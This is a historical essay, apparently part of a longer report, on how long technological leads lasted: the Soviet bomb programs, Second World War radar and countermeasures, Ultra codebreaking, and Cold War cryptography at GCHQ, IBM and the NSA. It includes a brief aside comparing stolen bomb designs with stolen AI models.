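Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, the first Soviet test, on August 29, 1949, came four years and nine days after the order. Soviet scientists had hoped to finish in two and a half years, but problems with their plutonium reactor added eighteen months.

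The Soviets had excellent intelligence. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had been passing nuclear secrets to Moscow since 1942. One history site describes the first Soviet device as identical to the Nagasaki bomb, while another, Lynceans, says only that it may have been very similar. The secrecy that hid the project from Japan and from most of its own workers did not hide it from the Soviet Union, the most important rival after the war.

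Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, lists other Soviet advantages, including captured or recruited German scientists and information that the United States made public after the war. He calls the Soviets' certain knowledge that a bomb could work an "incalculable advantage." Groves and Bush had committed $2 billion without that knowledge.

Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union took 48 months from Stalin's order to a test, while the United States took 31 from Roosevelt's approval. Stolen information could spare Soviet scientists dead ends, but they still needed mines, reactors and chemical works in a country that the war had devastated. Wellerstein has seen estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, slightly more than on the American one. A stolen AI model would be much quicker to exploit, because the thief would need only computers to run it on.

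Uranium was a serious bottleneck for the Soviets. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore containing at least 50 percent uranium, and it joined Britain in buying up foreign supplies. Steury reports that the Soviets often had to use ore with as little as 1 or 2 percent. By 1946 they were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

### The forecasts

In June 1945, a committee advising on atomic policy heard from executives whose companies had built and run the plants, and then estimated the American lead in production at three to ten years. That range turned out to be right. In October 1946, the CIA's first estimate was that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The start of that range was only a few months too late. But by July 1948 its analysts thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated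 this estimate five days before the Soviet test, and according to the National Security Archive, they still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date three days before President Truman announced the test in September 1949.

The CIA expected a Soviet bomb eventually and was surprised only by the date, but it had evidence that should have changed its forecast. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the quantity implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts instead trusted prewar geological surveys, which showed too little uranium for a program of that size.

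The Soviets were also surprised, because according to the History News Network, they did not know that the United States could detect and identify a distant nuclear explosion.

### What the monopoly achieved

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, the report on the Trinity test left Truman "tremendously pepped up", in the words of his secretary of war, Henry Stimson. Truman and Stimson hoped to trade technical information for Soviet concessions later, but they got little. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when the United States had about 50 bombs by the official count.

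Historians disagree about how the monopoly affected Stalin's behavior. Gar Alperovitz has argued that American leaders used the bomb on Japan partly to intimidate the Soviet Union. David Holloway concluded that the bomb probably made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak. It is hard to say how much the bomb did to prevent war. CIA analysts of the late 1940s thought a Soviet attack on the West unlikely, and Steury believes later research has vindicated them. An attack may have been unlikely because deterrence worked, or because an exhausted Soviet Union had no intention of attacking.

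Secrecy may have limited the bomb's political value at home. In a 1949 speech reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a few officials knew whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Congress and the public could hardly judge how much to demand of Stalin without knowing how strong their country was.

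The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly by copying the bomb, because there was no good countermeasure. Frisch and Peierls had foreseen this in 1940, when they wrote that the most effective reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb".

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union took less time to match the United States on the hydrogen bomb than on the fission bomb. Hydrogen bombs, or thermonuclear weapons, use a fission bomb to trigger the fusion of light nuclei, which supplies much of their energy. The United States first tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians who date the first Soviet thermonuclear weapon to August 1953, "a scant nine months" later.

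Whether that test counts is disputed. The Soviet device of 1953 wrapped layers of fusion fuel around a fission core, a design that could not be scaled up very far, and most of its energy came from fission. The Soviets did not test a two-stage hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion compresses a separate fusion stage, until November 1955. If only two-stage designs count, the Soviets were three years behind. But the American device of 1952 was the size of a building and no aircraft could carry it. The United States did not test a practical two-stage weapon until the spring of 1954, so the gap between practical two-stage weapons was about twenty months.

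All three figures are shorter than the four years for the fission bomb, most likely because the Soviet Union already had the mines, reactors and trained staff that had taken it so long to assemble the first time.

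## Radar and its countermeasures in the Second World War

The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, but in the Second World War the enemy usually countered a new radar device within months. Radar finds aircraft and ships by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. An enemy who knows the wavelength can drown out the echoes or build a receiver that warns him someone is searching. He can learn the wavelength by listening or by recovering a single set from a crashed aircraft.

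### Chain Home and the network behind it

On February 26, 1935, the British radio scientists Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins set up a receiver near a BBC transmitter at Daventry and picked up its broadcast reflected from a bomber up to eight miles away. RAF100 Schools' *The Battle of Britain and Radar* dates the first linked coastal stations, known as Chain Home, to the end of 1936. About twenty were working when war broke out in September 1939, four and a half years after the experiment, and they could detect aircraft roughly 100 miles away.

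Germany also had good radar. Its Freya set used a shorter wavelength than Chain Home and gave sharper readings, and *The Radar Net That Won the Battle of Britain* (MiGFlug, 2026) describes it as arguably the better device. Britain's advantage was in how it handled radar reports. Tests before the war had shown that reports were out of date by the time they reached the fighters. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, fixed this with dedicated telephone lines and a central filter room, where staff combined the reports into one picture and passed it to the controllers who directed the squadrons. According to the RAF Benevolent Fund, fighters could then stay on the ground until a raid was close, which spared both aircraft and pilots. *Dowding System* (Cartwright, 2024) counts searchlights, balloons and antiaircraft guns as parts of the same network. In 1940 Germany was only beginning to build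 a comparable system around its radar.

The German air force, the Luftwaffe, got around the network by attacking at night. Chain Home covered only the approaches over the sea, and once a raider crossed the coast in the dark, observers had to track it by sound. *The Blitz*, a chapter of an official history of the Royal Air Force (RAF), records that the Germans flew more than 12,000 night sorties between September 7 and November 13, 1940. The defenders claimed to have destroyed 81 aircraft, less than one for every 100 sorties.

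### The navigation beams, 1940–41

Bombers flying at night are hard to see, but they also have trouble seeing their targets. The Luftwaffe's first solution was Knickebein, a pair of radio beams sent from the Continent. The pilot flew along one beam, keeping to the steady tone at its center, and dropped his bombs where the second beam crossed it. The system was accurate to within about a square mile. It used the blind-landing receiver that every German bomber already carried, so the Luftwaffe could field it almost at once.

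R. V. Jones, the young physicist in charge of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, worked out what the beams were for in June 1940. He tells the story in *Scientific Intelligence*, a 1947 lecture that the CIA later reprinted. A leading expert on radio waves objected that such a beam could not bend far enough around the earth to reach a bomber over England. The Air Ministry nearly cancelled the flight to look for one because of his opinion, but Churchill insisted that it go ahead. On June 21 an RAF aircraft found a beam less than half a mile wide, passing over Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aircraft engines.

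The main night offensive began eleven weeks later, and by then the British had jammers ready, so Knickebein's window of advantage was close to zero. The first jammers were made from hospital diathermy sets, machines that warm the body with radio waves. By November German pilots distrusted Knickebein, partly because they thought fighters were likely to intercept them on a course the British knew.

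The second system, X-Gerät, was more precise. According to *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, a chapter of another official history, two cross-beams crossed the main beam at known points before the target. The time the bomber took to fly between these points gave its ground speed, and a device on board calculated when to release the bombs. Only one specialist unit had the equipment, so from November 1940 its crews marked targets with incendiaries for the other bombers. They led the raid on Coventry on November 14, in which 449 of the 509 bombers sent reached the city.

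British jammers failed against X-Gerät at first because of what Jones calls an unfortunate technical error, and became effective only in January 1941. X-Gerät therefore operated without effective jamming for about two months after the unit first served as pathfinders. How much damage this allowed is less clear, because the moon was so bright over Coventry that the crews hardly needed the beams, and no one can say how many bombs the later jamming sent astray. *The Blitz* credits dummy airfields and decoy fires with drawing about 5 percent of the German effort in the autumn, and jamming with a good deal more.

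The Germans also adapted. They had been setting up the beams on the afternoon before a raid, which often revealed the target to the British. In early 1941 they began to wait until the bombers were crossing the coast, which kept the target secret but made the system less efficient.

Y-Gerät, the third system, used a ground station that measured a bomber's distance by timing a signal the aircraft sent back. The British jammed it on the first night the Luftwaffe relied on it to mark targets. They had known for months what to expect from lucky guesses and an anonymous letter about German weapons that reached the British naval attaché in Oslo in 1939. The RAF Museum's *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare* gives the jammer's code name as Domino.

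Crashed bombers, prisoners and documents had supplied much of the intelligence on the beams. Jones found German defensive radar harder to investigate because it stayed on German-held territory, where it was much less likely to be captured than equipment flown over the enemy. His section did not photograph and pick up signals from its first German coastal radar station until February 1941, fifteen months after the Oslo letter had mentioned German radar.

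British night fighters improved during the same months. The first radar station able to follow aircraft inland opened in mid-October 1940, and by April 1941 eleven such stations were guiding fighters that carried small radars of their own. Night fighters claimed to have shot down 3 raiders in January and 96 in May. Even then, the defenders' claims amounted to only about 3.5 percent of German sorties. The Luftwaffe then left for the Russian front, so we don't know how it would have responded to the improved defenses.

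### Airborne radar and the U-boats, 1942–43

German submarines, called U-boats, had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic from their bases in France, and they had to surface on the way to recharge their batteries. *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue, 1990) uses both sides' records to reconstruct how Allied aircraft hunted the submarines there.

By late 1941 U-boats surfaced only at night. British aircraft had radar with a wavelength of about 1.5 meters, but it lost its target within the last mile, just when the crew needed to aim. Humphrey Leigh, an RAF officer working outside official channels, solved this by mounting a searchlight under the aircraft. Patrols with radar and the Leigh Light began in June 1942.

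The Germans had already taken one of these radars from a bomber that crashed in Tunisia that spring. They adapted a French receiver, Metox, to pick up its signal. Metox could detect the radar from farther away than the radar could detect a submarine, because the receiver needed only the outgoing pulse, which weakens with the square of the distance. The echo weakens again on the way back, so the signal that returns to the aircraft falls with the fourth power of the distance. McCue puts the realistic range of Metox at 15 miles and that of the radar at 5. At a patrol aircraft's usual speed, 15 miles gave a U-boat's crew about six minutes to dive. The British advantage lasted about three months if it ended when Metox went into use in September, or six if it ended when the whole U-boat fleet had the receiver in December.

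In February 1940, John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, had already built the cavity magnetron, a copper block with hollow chambers that generates powerful radio waves. The waves were about ten centimeters long, too short for Metox to detect. Aircraft with centimeter-wave radar began to patrol the bay in February 1943, three years after the invention.

Grouped by phase, McCue's monthly figures show how the contest swung:

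| Period | Main change | Sightings per 1,000 flying hours | Average number of U-boats in the bay | U-boats sunk there by aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 1942 | Radar and searchlight at night | 8.9 | 5.1 | 3 |
| October 1942–January 1943 | Metox in use | 4.0 | 8.5 | 1 |
| February–July 1943 | Centimeter-wave radar | 11.0 | 10.1 | 27 |
| August–December 1943 | U-boats stay submerged; new receiver | 1.8 | 8.4 | 10 |

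After Metox appeared, aircrews saw U-boats less than half as often, although there were many more of them to see. Shorter days explain part of the drop, but McCue finds that sightings still swing after he adjusts for the season. A German mistake partly caused the jump in sightings in 1943. In April Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, ordered them to cross on the surface by day and fight aircraft with their guns, which made them easier to find by eye. Aircrews reported 98 sightings in May, the highest monthly figure of the campaign.

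The magnetron was nearly impossible to destroy in a crash, and some British officials wanted submarine hunters to get the new radar sets first because they were less likely to lose one to the enemy. The RAF's Bomber Command flew the sets over the Continent anyway. The Luftwaffe recovered one near Rotterdam almost immediately.

Even so, the German navy took until September to connect centimeter-wave radar with its losses. Wartime analysts cited by McCue suspected a "criminal lack of liaison" between the German air and naval staffs. That may be too simple, because the research site Ghost Bombers quotes the navy's head of ordnance reporting on a captured British radio device as early as February. The navy tested a receiver for the new wavelength in May, but it was so insensitive that it picked up nothing, which seemed to prove that no such radar was in use. A willingness to doubt that test would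 have helped more than better engineering. Officers instead blamed the losses on infrared detectors, and then on radio emissions from Metox itself. A British prisoner encouraged the second idea with a false story, and by August 12, according to Ghost Bombers, the navy had told its boats to stop using Metox.

A change in tactics ended this advantage before better equipment did. In July Dönitz ordered his boats to stay under water as much as possible, and in August sightings fell from 81 to 7. Counting from February, the advantage had lasted about five months. An improved receiver, Naxos, arrived in October, but a really good one did not arrive until April 1944.

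McCue estimates the effect of the delay with a model of the whole Atlantic campaign. In the model, if Naxos had entered service in April 1943, the U-boats would have sunk only seven more merchant ships, out of about 1,700 in two years. Staying submerged throughout would have reduced their total from 1,707 to 1,568, because slow crossings used up time they could have spent hunting. The model is simplified, but its results suggest that the number of sightings is a poor measure of an electronic lead. Repairs and refueling at sea mattered more, and codebreaking helped the Allies destroy the tanker submarines that did the refueling.

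### Foil over Hamburg, and why both sides had held it back

The simplest radar countermeasure was a strip of paper backed with aluminum foil. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects its waves strongly, and a bundle of them drifting down looks like a bomber on the radar screen. The British called it Window and the Germans called it Düppel. Both had tested it by 1942 but then withheld it from their bomber crews.

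Both sides held back foil because it was easy to copy. It took little industry to make, and the enemy could pick up a sample from a field the morning after it was dropped. Britain's Fighter Command feared that German bombers would use foil to blind the radars that had only recently made night defense work. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, stopped the German trials in case the British heard of them, which also kept German engineers from preparing a defense.

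The War Illustrated's *Now It Can Be Told!* (1946) reports that Bomber Command could use radio countermeasures in general from 1942. The delay in using foil was a choice, and we can roughly estimate how many aircraft were lost because of it. From March to July 1943 Bomber Command flew 18,506 sorties against the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and lost 4.7 percent of them, or about 870 aircraft. It then used foil in four raids on Hamburg and lost 2.8 percent. At that rate, it would have lost about 520 aircraft over the Ruhr. The difference of 350 bombers, most with crews of seven, probably overstates the losses foil would have prevented, because the Germans would have started adapting to it in March instead of July.

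By the summer of 1943 Britain had less to fear from Germany copying its radar-jamming foil. Most of the German bomber force was busy elsewhere, while Bomber Command could send more than 700 aircraft in one night. British night fighters were also getting centimeter-wave radars, which were less affected by foil. Britain would gain more than it lost if both sides used foil, and Churchill approved its use in July.

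On the night of July 24, the British attacked Hamburg with 791 bombers, which dropped foil as they flew. German night defense depended on ground controllers who used radar to steer one fighter at a time toward one bomber, and the foil filled their screens with false echoes. The radars on the fighters and those that aimed the anti-aircraft guns failed too. The British lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent in earlier raids on the city.

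The advantage began to shrink within days. Losses in the next three big raids on Hamburg were 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 percent, although a thunderstorm brought down some of the aircraft in the last one. The Luftwaffe had already been experimenting with single-seat fighters that hunted over the target by the light of fires and searchlights, and it now sent up many more. Controllers, who had been trying to guide each fighter, now broadcast a running commentary on where the mass of bombers was heading, so that pilots could join it and search by eye. On August 23 Bomber Command lost 56 of 727 aircraft over Berlin, or nearly 8 percent, though Berlin was a longer and more dangerous trip than Hamburg or the Ruhr.

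Measured by losses, the British advantage lasted about a month before new German tactics ended it. New equipment came later, and by early 1944 many German night fighters carried a radar called SN-2, which the short strips hardly affected because its wavelength was more than three meters. Bomber Command's losses in its winter campaign against Berlin averaged 5.8 percent. The SN-2's advantage lasted about six months, until a German crew landed at an English airfield by mistake in July 1944 and the British examined the radar and cut longer strips.

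The Germans did copy the tactic, as Fighter Command had feared. Their bombers dropped foil in raids on London in early 1944, but they were few and faced much better defenses, and the Luftwaffe lost some 300 of them for little result. The fear had been reasonable in 1942, but the British arguably acted on it for several months too long.

Withholding a device makes most sense when the enemy can copy it quickly and would gain more from it. The case for withholding it is weaker when the enemy probably has the idea already, as Germany did. McCue also argues against waiting for a device that cannot be countered. He concludes from the Bay of Biscay campaign that a series of temporary advantages can be worth as much as a permanent one, provided the next device is ready when the enemy counters the last one. One side or the other changed its equipment or tactics there about every five months, and the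 effect of a typical change faded within two months.

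## Secret codebreaking from Ultra to the Cold War

Codebreaking, unlike radar foil, leaves nothing behind for an enemy to find, so he can lose ships for years because someone is reading his messages and blame something else. In the Second World War, British intelligence used the name Ultra for what it learned from the more important enemy ciphers, most famously the German Enigma. Germany did not discover Ultra during the war, and the public did not learn of it until the 1970s.

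### How Enigma worked

Enigma was a portable machine with a keyboard, a panel of lamps and three rotors, which are wheels with 26 electrical contacts on each side and scrambled wiring between them. When the operator pressed a letter, current ran through the rotors, turned around at a reflector and came back by another path to light a lamp under a different letter. Each key press also turned at least one rotor, so pressing A twice usually lit two different lamps. A plugboard on the front swapped pairs of letters on the way in and on the way out.

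To read the message, the receiver typed the cipher text into a machine with the same settings. These came from a daily key, which listed the rotors to use, their order, and the letters to connect on the plugboard. The German army and air force chose and ordered three rotors from a set of five, which gave 60 possibilities. With 17,576 starting positions and about 150 trillion ways to connect ten plugboard cables, there were about 1.6 × 10²⁰ combinations in all. Capturing a machine was therefore little help without the key.

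### Polish mathematics and British machines

In late 1932 Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring of the rotors without seeing a military machine. French intelligence had bought some old daily keys from a German and passed them to the Poles, but Rejewski mainly exploited a German procedure. The operator chose a three-letter starting position for each message and enciphered it twice at the beginning, in case of transmission errors. The first and fourth letters of every message therefore stood for the same unknown letter.

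With enough messages from one day, Rejewski could list which fourth letter went with each first letter. If A went with F, F with K, and K with A, the three letters formed a loop. He realized that the plugboard changed the letters in these loops but not the loops' lengths, so he could ignore its trillions of settings. The Germans had only three rotors at the time, which left 105,456 combinations of rotor order and position. By about 1936, the Poles had compiled a card catalog of the loop lengths for every combination.

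In December 1938 the Germans added two rotors, which multiplied the number of possible rotor orders by ten. The Poles understood the change but lacked the equipment to keep up with it. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* says they gave the British an Enigma machine and all five rotors in August 1939.

The British codebreakers worked at Bletchley Park, a country house northwest of London. In May 1940 the Germans stopped making the mistake of enciphering the starting position twice, but by then Alan Turing had designed a machine, the bombe, that did not depend on it. The bombe needed a crib, a guess at some words in the message. Because of the reflector, Enigma could never encipher a letter as itself, so the codebreakers slid the crib along the cipher text until no letter sat opposite itself. The bombe then ran through the rotor positions and rejected those that led to a contradiction,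 such as one letter connected to two others on the plugboard.

The navy's Enigma was harder to break because its operators chose from eight rotors, which allowed 336 orders and made a full search take more than five times as long, and because Bletchley had almost no cribs. The Royal Navy seized keys from two German weather ships, which let Bletchley read the main naval cipher without delay in June and July 1941. From August the codebreakers could find the keys themselves. Sometimes the Royal Air Force laid mines just to obtain a crib, since the Germans would report the clearance in both Enigma and a simpler cipher that Bletchley could already read.

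The Germans at one time ran about fifty Enigma networks with different keys, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park had to start most of their work on them again every midnight. Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 in early 1944. *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993) puts output at 30,000 decrypted messages a month, rising to 90,000. Some of these messages were in a more complex teleprinter cipher used by the German high command. The British built Colossus, the first working electronic computer, to help break it.

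Prompt reading of the naval traffic came eight and a half years after Rejewski's discovery and 22 months after the Polish gift. Even when a cipher had been broken, the decrypted messages were not immediately useful. Bletchley read German air force messages regularly from the spring of 1940, but Hinsley (1992), in an earlier lecture also titled *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, dates Ultra's contribution from the spring of 1941. Until then the British lacked the procedures and expertise to get the results to commanders safely and use them. Hinsley had worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence.

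### The Atlantic with and without Enigma

The navy used the decrypts mainly to steer convoys around waiting U-boats. Bletchley then lost access for ten and a half months in 1942, so the Battle of the Atlantic gives a rough test of how much the decrypts mattered.

| Period | Access to U-boat messages | Shipping sunk by U-boats, tons per month | U-boats lost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–June 1941 | Late or none until June | 282,000 | 3 |
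| July–December 1941 | Prompt | 120,000 | 4 |
| January 1942 | Prompt | 327,000 | 3 |
| February–November 1942 | None for Atlantic U-boats | 561,000 | 8 |
| December 1942–February 1943 | Restored December 13, sometimes late | 298,000 | 10 |
| March 1943 | Lost for nine days | 627,000 | 15 |
| April–June 1943 | Most days | 230,000 | 24 |

The blackout began on February 1, 1942, when the U-boats adopted an Enigma with a fourth rotor and a separate cipher for their Atlantic and Mediterranean traffic. They also had a new edition of the codebook for weather reports, and those reports had been Bletchley's best source of cribs. On October 30, British sailors boarded the sinking U-559 near Port Said and took the new codebook, but two of them went down with the submarine. The codebook helped Bletchley discover that U-boat operators left the fourth rotor in a neutral position when they sent weather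 reports, so a search that could have taken 442 hours of bombe time needed only 17. Erskine doubts that Bletchley could have broken the cipher before mid-1943, if at all, without the captured book.

Monthly losses during the blackout were almost five times as high as in late 1941, but most of that rise had other causes. Losses had already jumped in January, while Bletchley was still reading the messages. The United States had entered the war, and U-boats were moving to the American coast, where they found ships sailing alone and without escorts. Better convoy routing would not have saved those ships. Germany also had more U-boats at sea each month.

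The winter of 1942–43 is a fairer test, because the U-boats had returned to the convoy routes. Sinkings fell from 729,000 tons in November to 203,000 in January, although the number of U-boats on patrol kept growing. Erskine estimates that the decrypts probably saved 500,000 to 750,000 tons in December and January. Midwinter storms must account for some of the drop.

Estimates for 1941 are also uncertain. Hinsley cites a calculation that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping, or 350 ships, in the second half of the year. If losses had continued at the rate of the previous four months, they would have been about 970,000 tons higher than they were. The rest of the estimate comes from allowing for the growth of the U-boat fleet, and Erskine calls estimates of this size "over-simplistic". Germany also moved 21 U-boats to the Mediterranean in those months, though Hinsley credits Ultra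 with this too, because it had helped the British sink so many Axis supply ships there.

In March 1943 Allied shipping losses came close to their worst level of the war, even though Bletchley could read most of the month's traffic. Convoys HX 229 and SC 122 lost 22 ships in the largest convoy battle of the war, while the Germans lost one U-boat. According to Hinsley, there were now too many U-boats to steer around. The Allies stopped relying on evasion, and from the end of March stronger escorts attacked the U-boats near the convoys. Long-range aircraft closed the mid-ocean gap in air patrols, and the escorts had better radar, direction finders for U-boat radio signals and support from small aircraft carriers. In May the Germans lost 41 U-boats and withdrew from the North Atlantic. Hinsley credits the success of evasive routing to Ultra alone but treats Ultra as one of several causes of the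 victory in May.

The military historian John Keegan gives Ultra less weight. In *The Battle of the Atlantic* (2007), he concludes that the Allies could have won the battle without the codebreakers, though their work helped to tip the balance. He cites Clay Blair's count that U-boats sank only 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys. This figure is weak evidence, since some of those ships arrived safely only because Ultra had kept them away from U-boats. Keegan's list of 713 lost U-boats is stronger evidence. Warships sank 240 of them, land-based aircraft 204, carrier aircraft 39, and ships and aircraft together 84. Decrypts could direct these forces to the right part of the ocean, but the forces still had to find and sink the submarines there.

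### The Germans were reading convoy messages too

German naval codebreakers had broken Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British and American navies shared for convoy escort. *Ultra in the Atlantic* (Bray, 1994), an edited version of a US Navy internal history, describes how analysts in Washington discovered this. When they began reading U-boat messages in December 1942, they noticed that headquarters kept telling the boats when to expect a convoy. It took them until May 1943 to prove that the information came from the cipher, and the Allies replaced it on June 10. That autumn they found that its successor was compromised too.

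Poor Allied security therefore caused some of the losses of 1942 and early 1943 that seem to have resulted from the blackout. John Ferris, who wrote the official history of GCHQ, the British agency that succeeded the Bletchley organization, goes further. He thinks Germany had the overall advantage in codebreaking early in the war, as BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* reports. The Allies later had an advantage that the Germans lacked, because reading Enigma let them find out which of their own ciphers were compromised.

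### Crete, and how far Ultra shortened the war

In May 1941 Bletchley gave the defenders of Crete full and timely details of the German plan to seize the island from the air. The warning let them inflict heavy losses on the German parachute troops, but the Germans still took the island. Many of the defenders had just escaped from Greece without their heavy weapons, and no British aircraft remained on Crete when the attack began. Staff at Bletchley felt at the time that commanders had misused their work, but Hinsley later thought they might have been wrong. Ferris argues more generally, in an interview carried by MyJoyOnline, that intelligence cannot win a war by itself because "you have to have force".

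The next year Ultra helped more in North Africa, where the British had the ships and aircraft to act on it. Decrypts guided attacks on the convoys supplying General Erwin Rommel's army, which lost 45 percent of the cargo sent to it in October 1942. But Hinsley thinks Ultra mattered less at the battle of Alamein that month than a British superiority of about five to one in tanks and in the air.

Hinsley concluded in 1993 that Ultra shortened the war in Europe and the Atlantic by at least two years and probably by four. Without it, he argued, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, and clearing North Africa would have taken at least another year. The U-boats would have delayed the build-up in Britain, so the Allies could not have landed in Normandy before 1946. They would then have faced finished coastal defenses, new jet aircraft and faster submarines. He thought the Allies would still have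 won eventually, since the Soviet Union had survived the German invasion and the United States had joined the war.

Each step in Hinsley's estimate depends on the one before, and the later ones are largely guesswork. The most obvious difficulty is the atomic bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the first bombs were ready that summer, so a Germany still fighting in 1946 would have been a likely target. When asked about this, Hinsley agreed that the prospects of using the bomb on Germany would have been "quite high", but he had left it out of his estimate as too speculative. The United States had very few bombs, so using them might not have ended the war at once, but four more years of fighting seem unlikely.

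Hinsley also gave lower figures. The British Academy memoir *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* records his view that without Ultra the war would certainly have lasted a year longer, and perhaps two. Ferris accepts that Bletchley hastened victory, though not necessarily by as much as earlier estimates claimed. One year is easier to defend than four because it requires only that the U-boats and the loss of Egypt would have delayed the Normandy landings from 1944 to 1945.

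### How the secret lasted until 1974

The Germans could have shut out Bletchley if they had known about it. The fourth rotor and the new codebook had nearly done so in 1942. The Italians, who relied mostly on codebooks, occasionally warned their allies that machine ciphers might not be safe. Bletchley could not read the new Italian military codebooks of 1940, but it did break the one machine cipher the Italian forces used. The Germans held several inquiries and each time decided that Enigma was sound. Hinsley thought they were nearly right, because breaking it every day took machinery they had not imagined.

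The British encouraged this mistake. Before they attacked a supply ship in the Mediterranean, an aircraft or submarine had to come upon it, apparently by chance, and send a sighting report for the enemy to intercept. According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there when it had 25. The rule tied up reconnaissance aircraft, of which Malta had only three, and must sometimes have delayed an attack.

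The British found it harder to disguise the fact that more U-boats were seeing fewer convoys, so they spread false stories of a radar that could detect submerged U-boats from hundreds of miles away. The Germans put great effort into radar receivers, infrared detectors and decoys, none of which could protect them from codebreaking. In December 1943, one U-boat captain reported that a light had approached from the horizon, turning from white to yellow to red. Another captain replied that he had seen the same thing three times in a day and that it was the planet Venus each time.

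The British were wary of sharing the secret with the Soviet Union because decrypts showed that Germany was reading Soviet ciphers. They sent Moscow summaries and attributed them to well-placed German officers. But a Soviet agent at Bletchley was passing on actual decrypts around the time of the battle of Kursk in 1943, so Moscow knew the source. The Soviet Union, soon to be the West's main rival, had learned a secret kept from Germany, as it did with the atomic bomb.

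Britain kept Ultra secret for nearly thirty years after the war. Some governments still used rotor machines, and cryptographers had little reason to advertise their methods anyway. Books by Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, and F. W. Winterbotham, who had helped to distribute Ultra, made it public in 1973 and 1974. Bell (2001) writes in *Decoding History* that historians who then hurried to include Ultra often exaggerated its importance.

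### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s a sender and a receiver needed to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages, and armed forces had to print, guard and deliver keys in vast quantities. James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, assumed like everyone else that this was unavoidable. He then came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report proposing that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract the noise he had added. Ellis realized that no shared secret is necessary if the receiver takes part in the encryption. He proved in January 1970 that this was possible in principle, as he recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*.

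His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The receiver picks two prime numbers, multiplies them and publishes the result. With 5 and 7, the published number is 35. To send the message 2, the sender raises 2 to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. The receiver uses the two primes to calculate a second exponent *d*, such that

35 × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24.

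The smallest *d* that works is 11. Raising 18 to the 11th power and dividing by 35 gives a remainder of 2, which is the message. Factoring 35 is easy, but no computer of the time could have factored the product of two primes hundreds of digits long.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in California, published the idea of public-key cryptography in June 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described a practical method, of which Cocks's is a special case, in April 1977. GCHQ was therefore ahead by about six and a half years on the idea and a little under three and a half on the method. It did not officially disclose its work until 1997. By then, outsiders had long ago built the technology into ordinary commerce.

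GCHQ may have gained little from being first to discover public-key encryption. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier argues that GCHQ did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, or see its discovery as a solution to key management. The second point is doubtful, because Ellis begins his account with that problem. But his account leaves out any applications, so we don't know whether Britain used the method militarily before the public had it.

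### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA

The second lead was a way to attack ciphers. In 1974 a team at IBM was designing what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American standard for commercial encryption. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round combines message bits with key bits using XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, and then passes the result through eight lookup tables.

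Suppose an attacker has two messages *a* and *b* encrypted with the same unknown key *k*. Their difference is unaffected by the key:

(*a* XOR *k*) XOR (*b* XOR *k*) = *a* XOR *b*

The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to a table, though not the inputs themselves. Differential cryptanalysis exploits tables that turn such a difference into one particular output difference unusually often. The attacker can follow that pattern through later rounds, and enough pairs of messages will eventually reveal parts of the key.

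Coppersmith (1994) writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that he and his IBM colleagues knew about differential cryptanalysis and chose DES's substitution tables to resist it. They limited to one quarter the probability that any pattern of differences between two messages would pass through an active table, meaning one whose inputs differed. They aimed for an average of at least 1.6 active tables per round, or about 19 over 12 rounds. If the tables are treated as independent, the whole pattern would hold at most once in about 270 billion tries. The best such attack later published needed the target's own machine to encrypt more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

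After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, IBM kept secret its reasons for the design of the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and reduced the United States' lead. The secrecy made people suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES, but the secret design choices made it stronger. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the technique in 1988, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes an attack that broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer.

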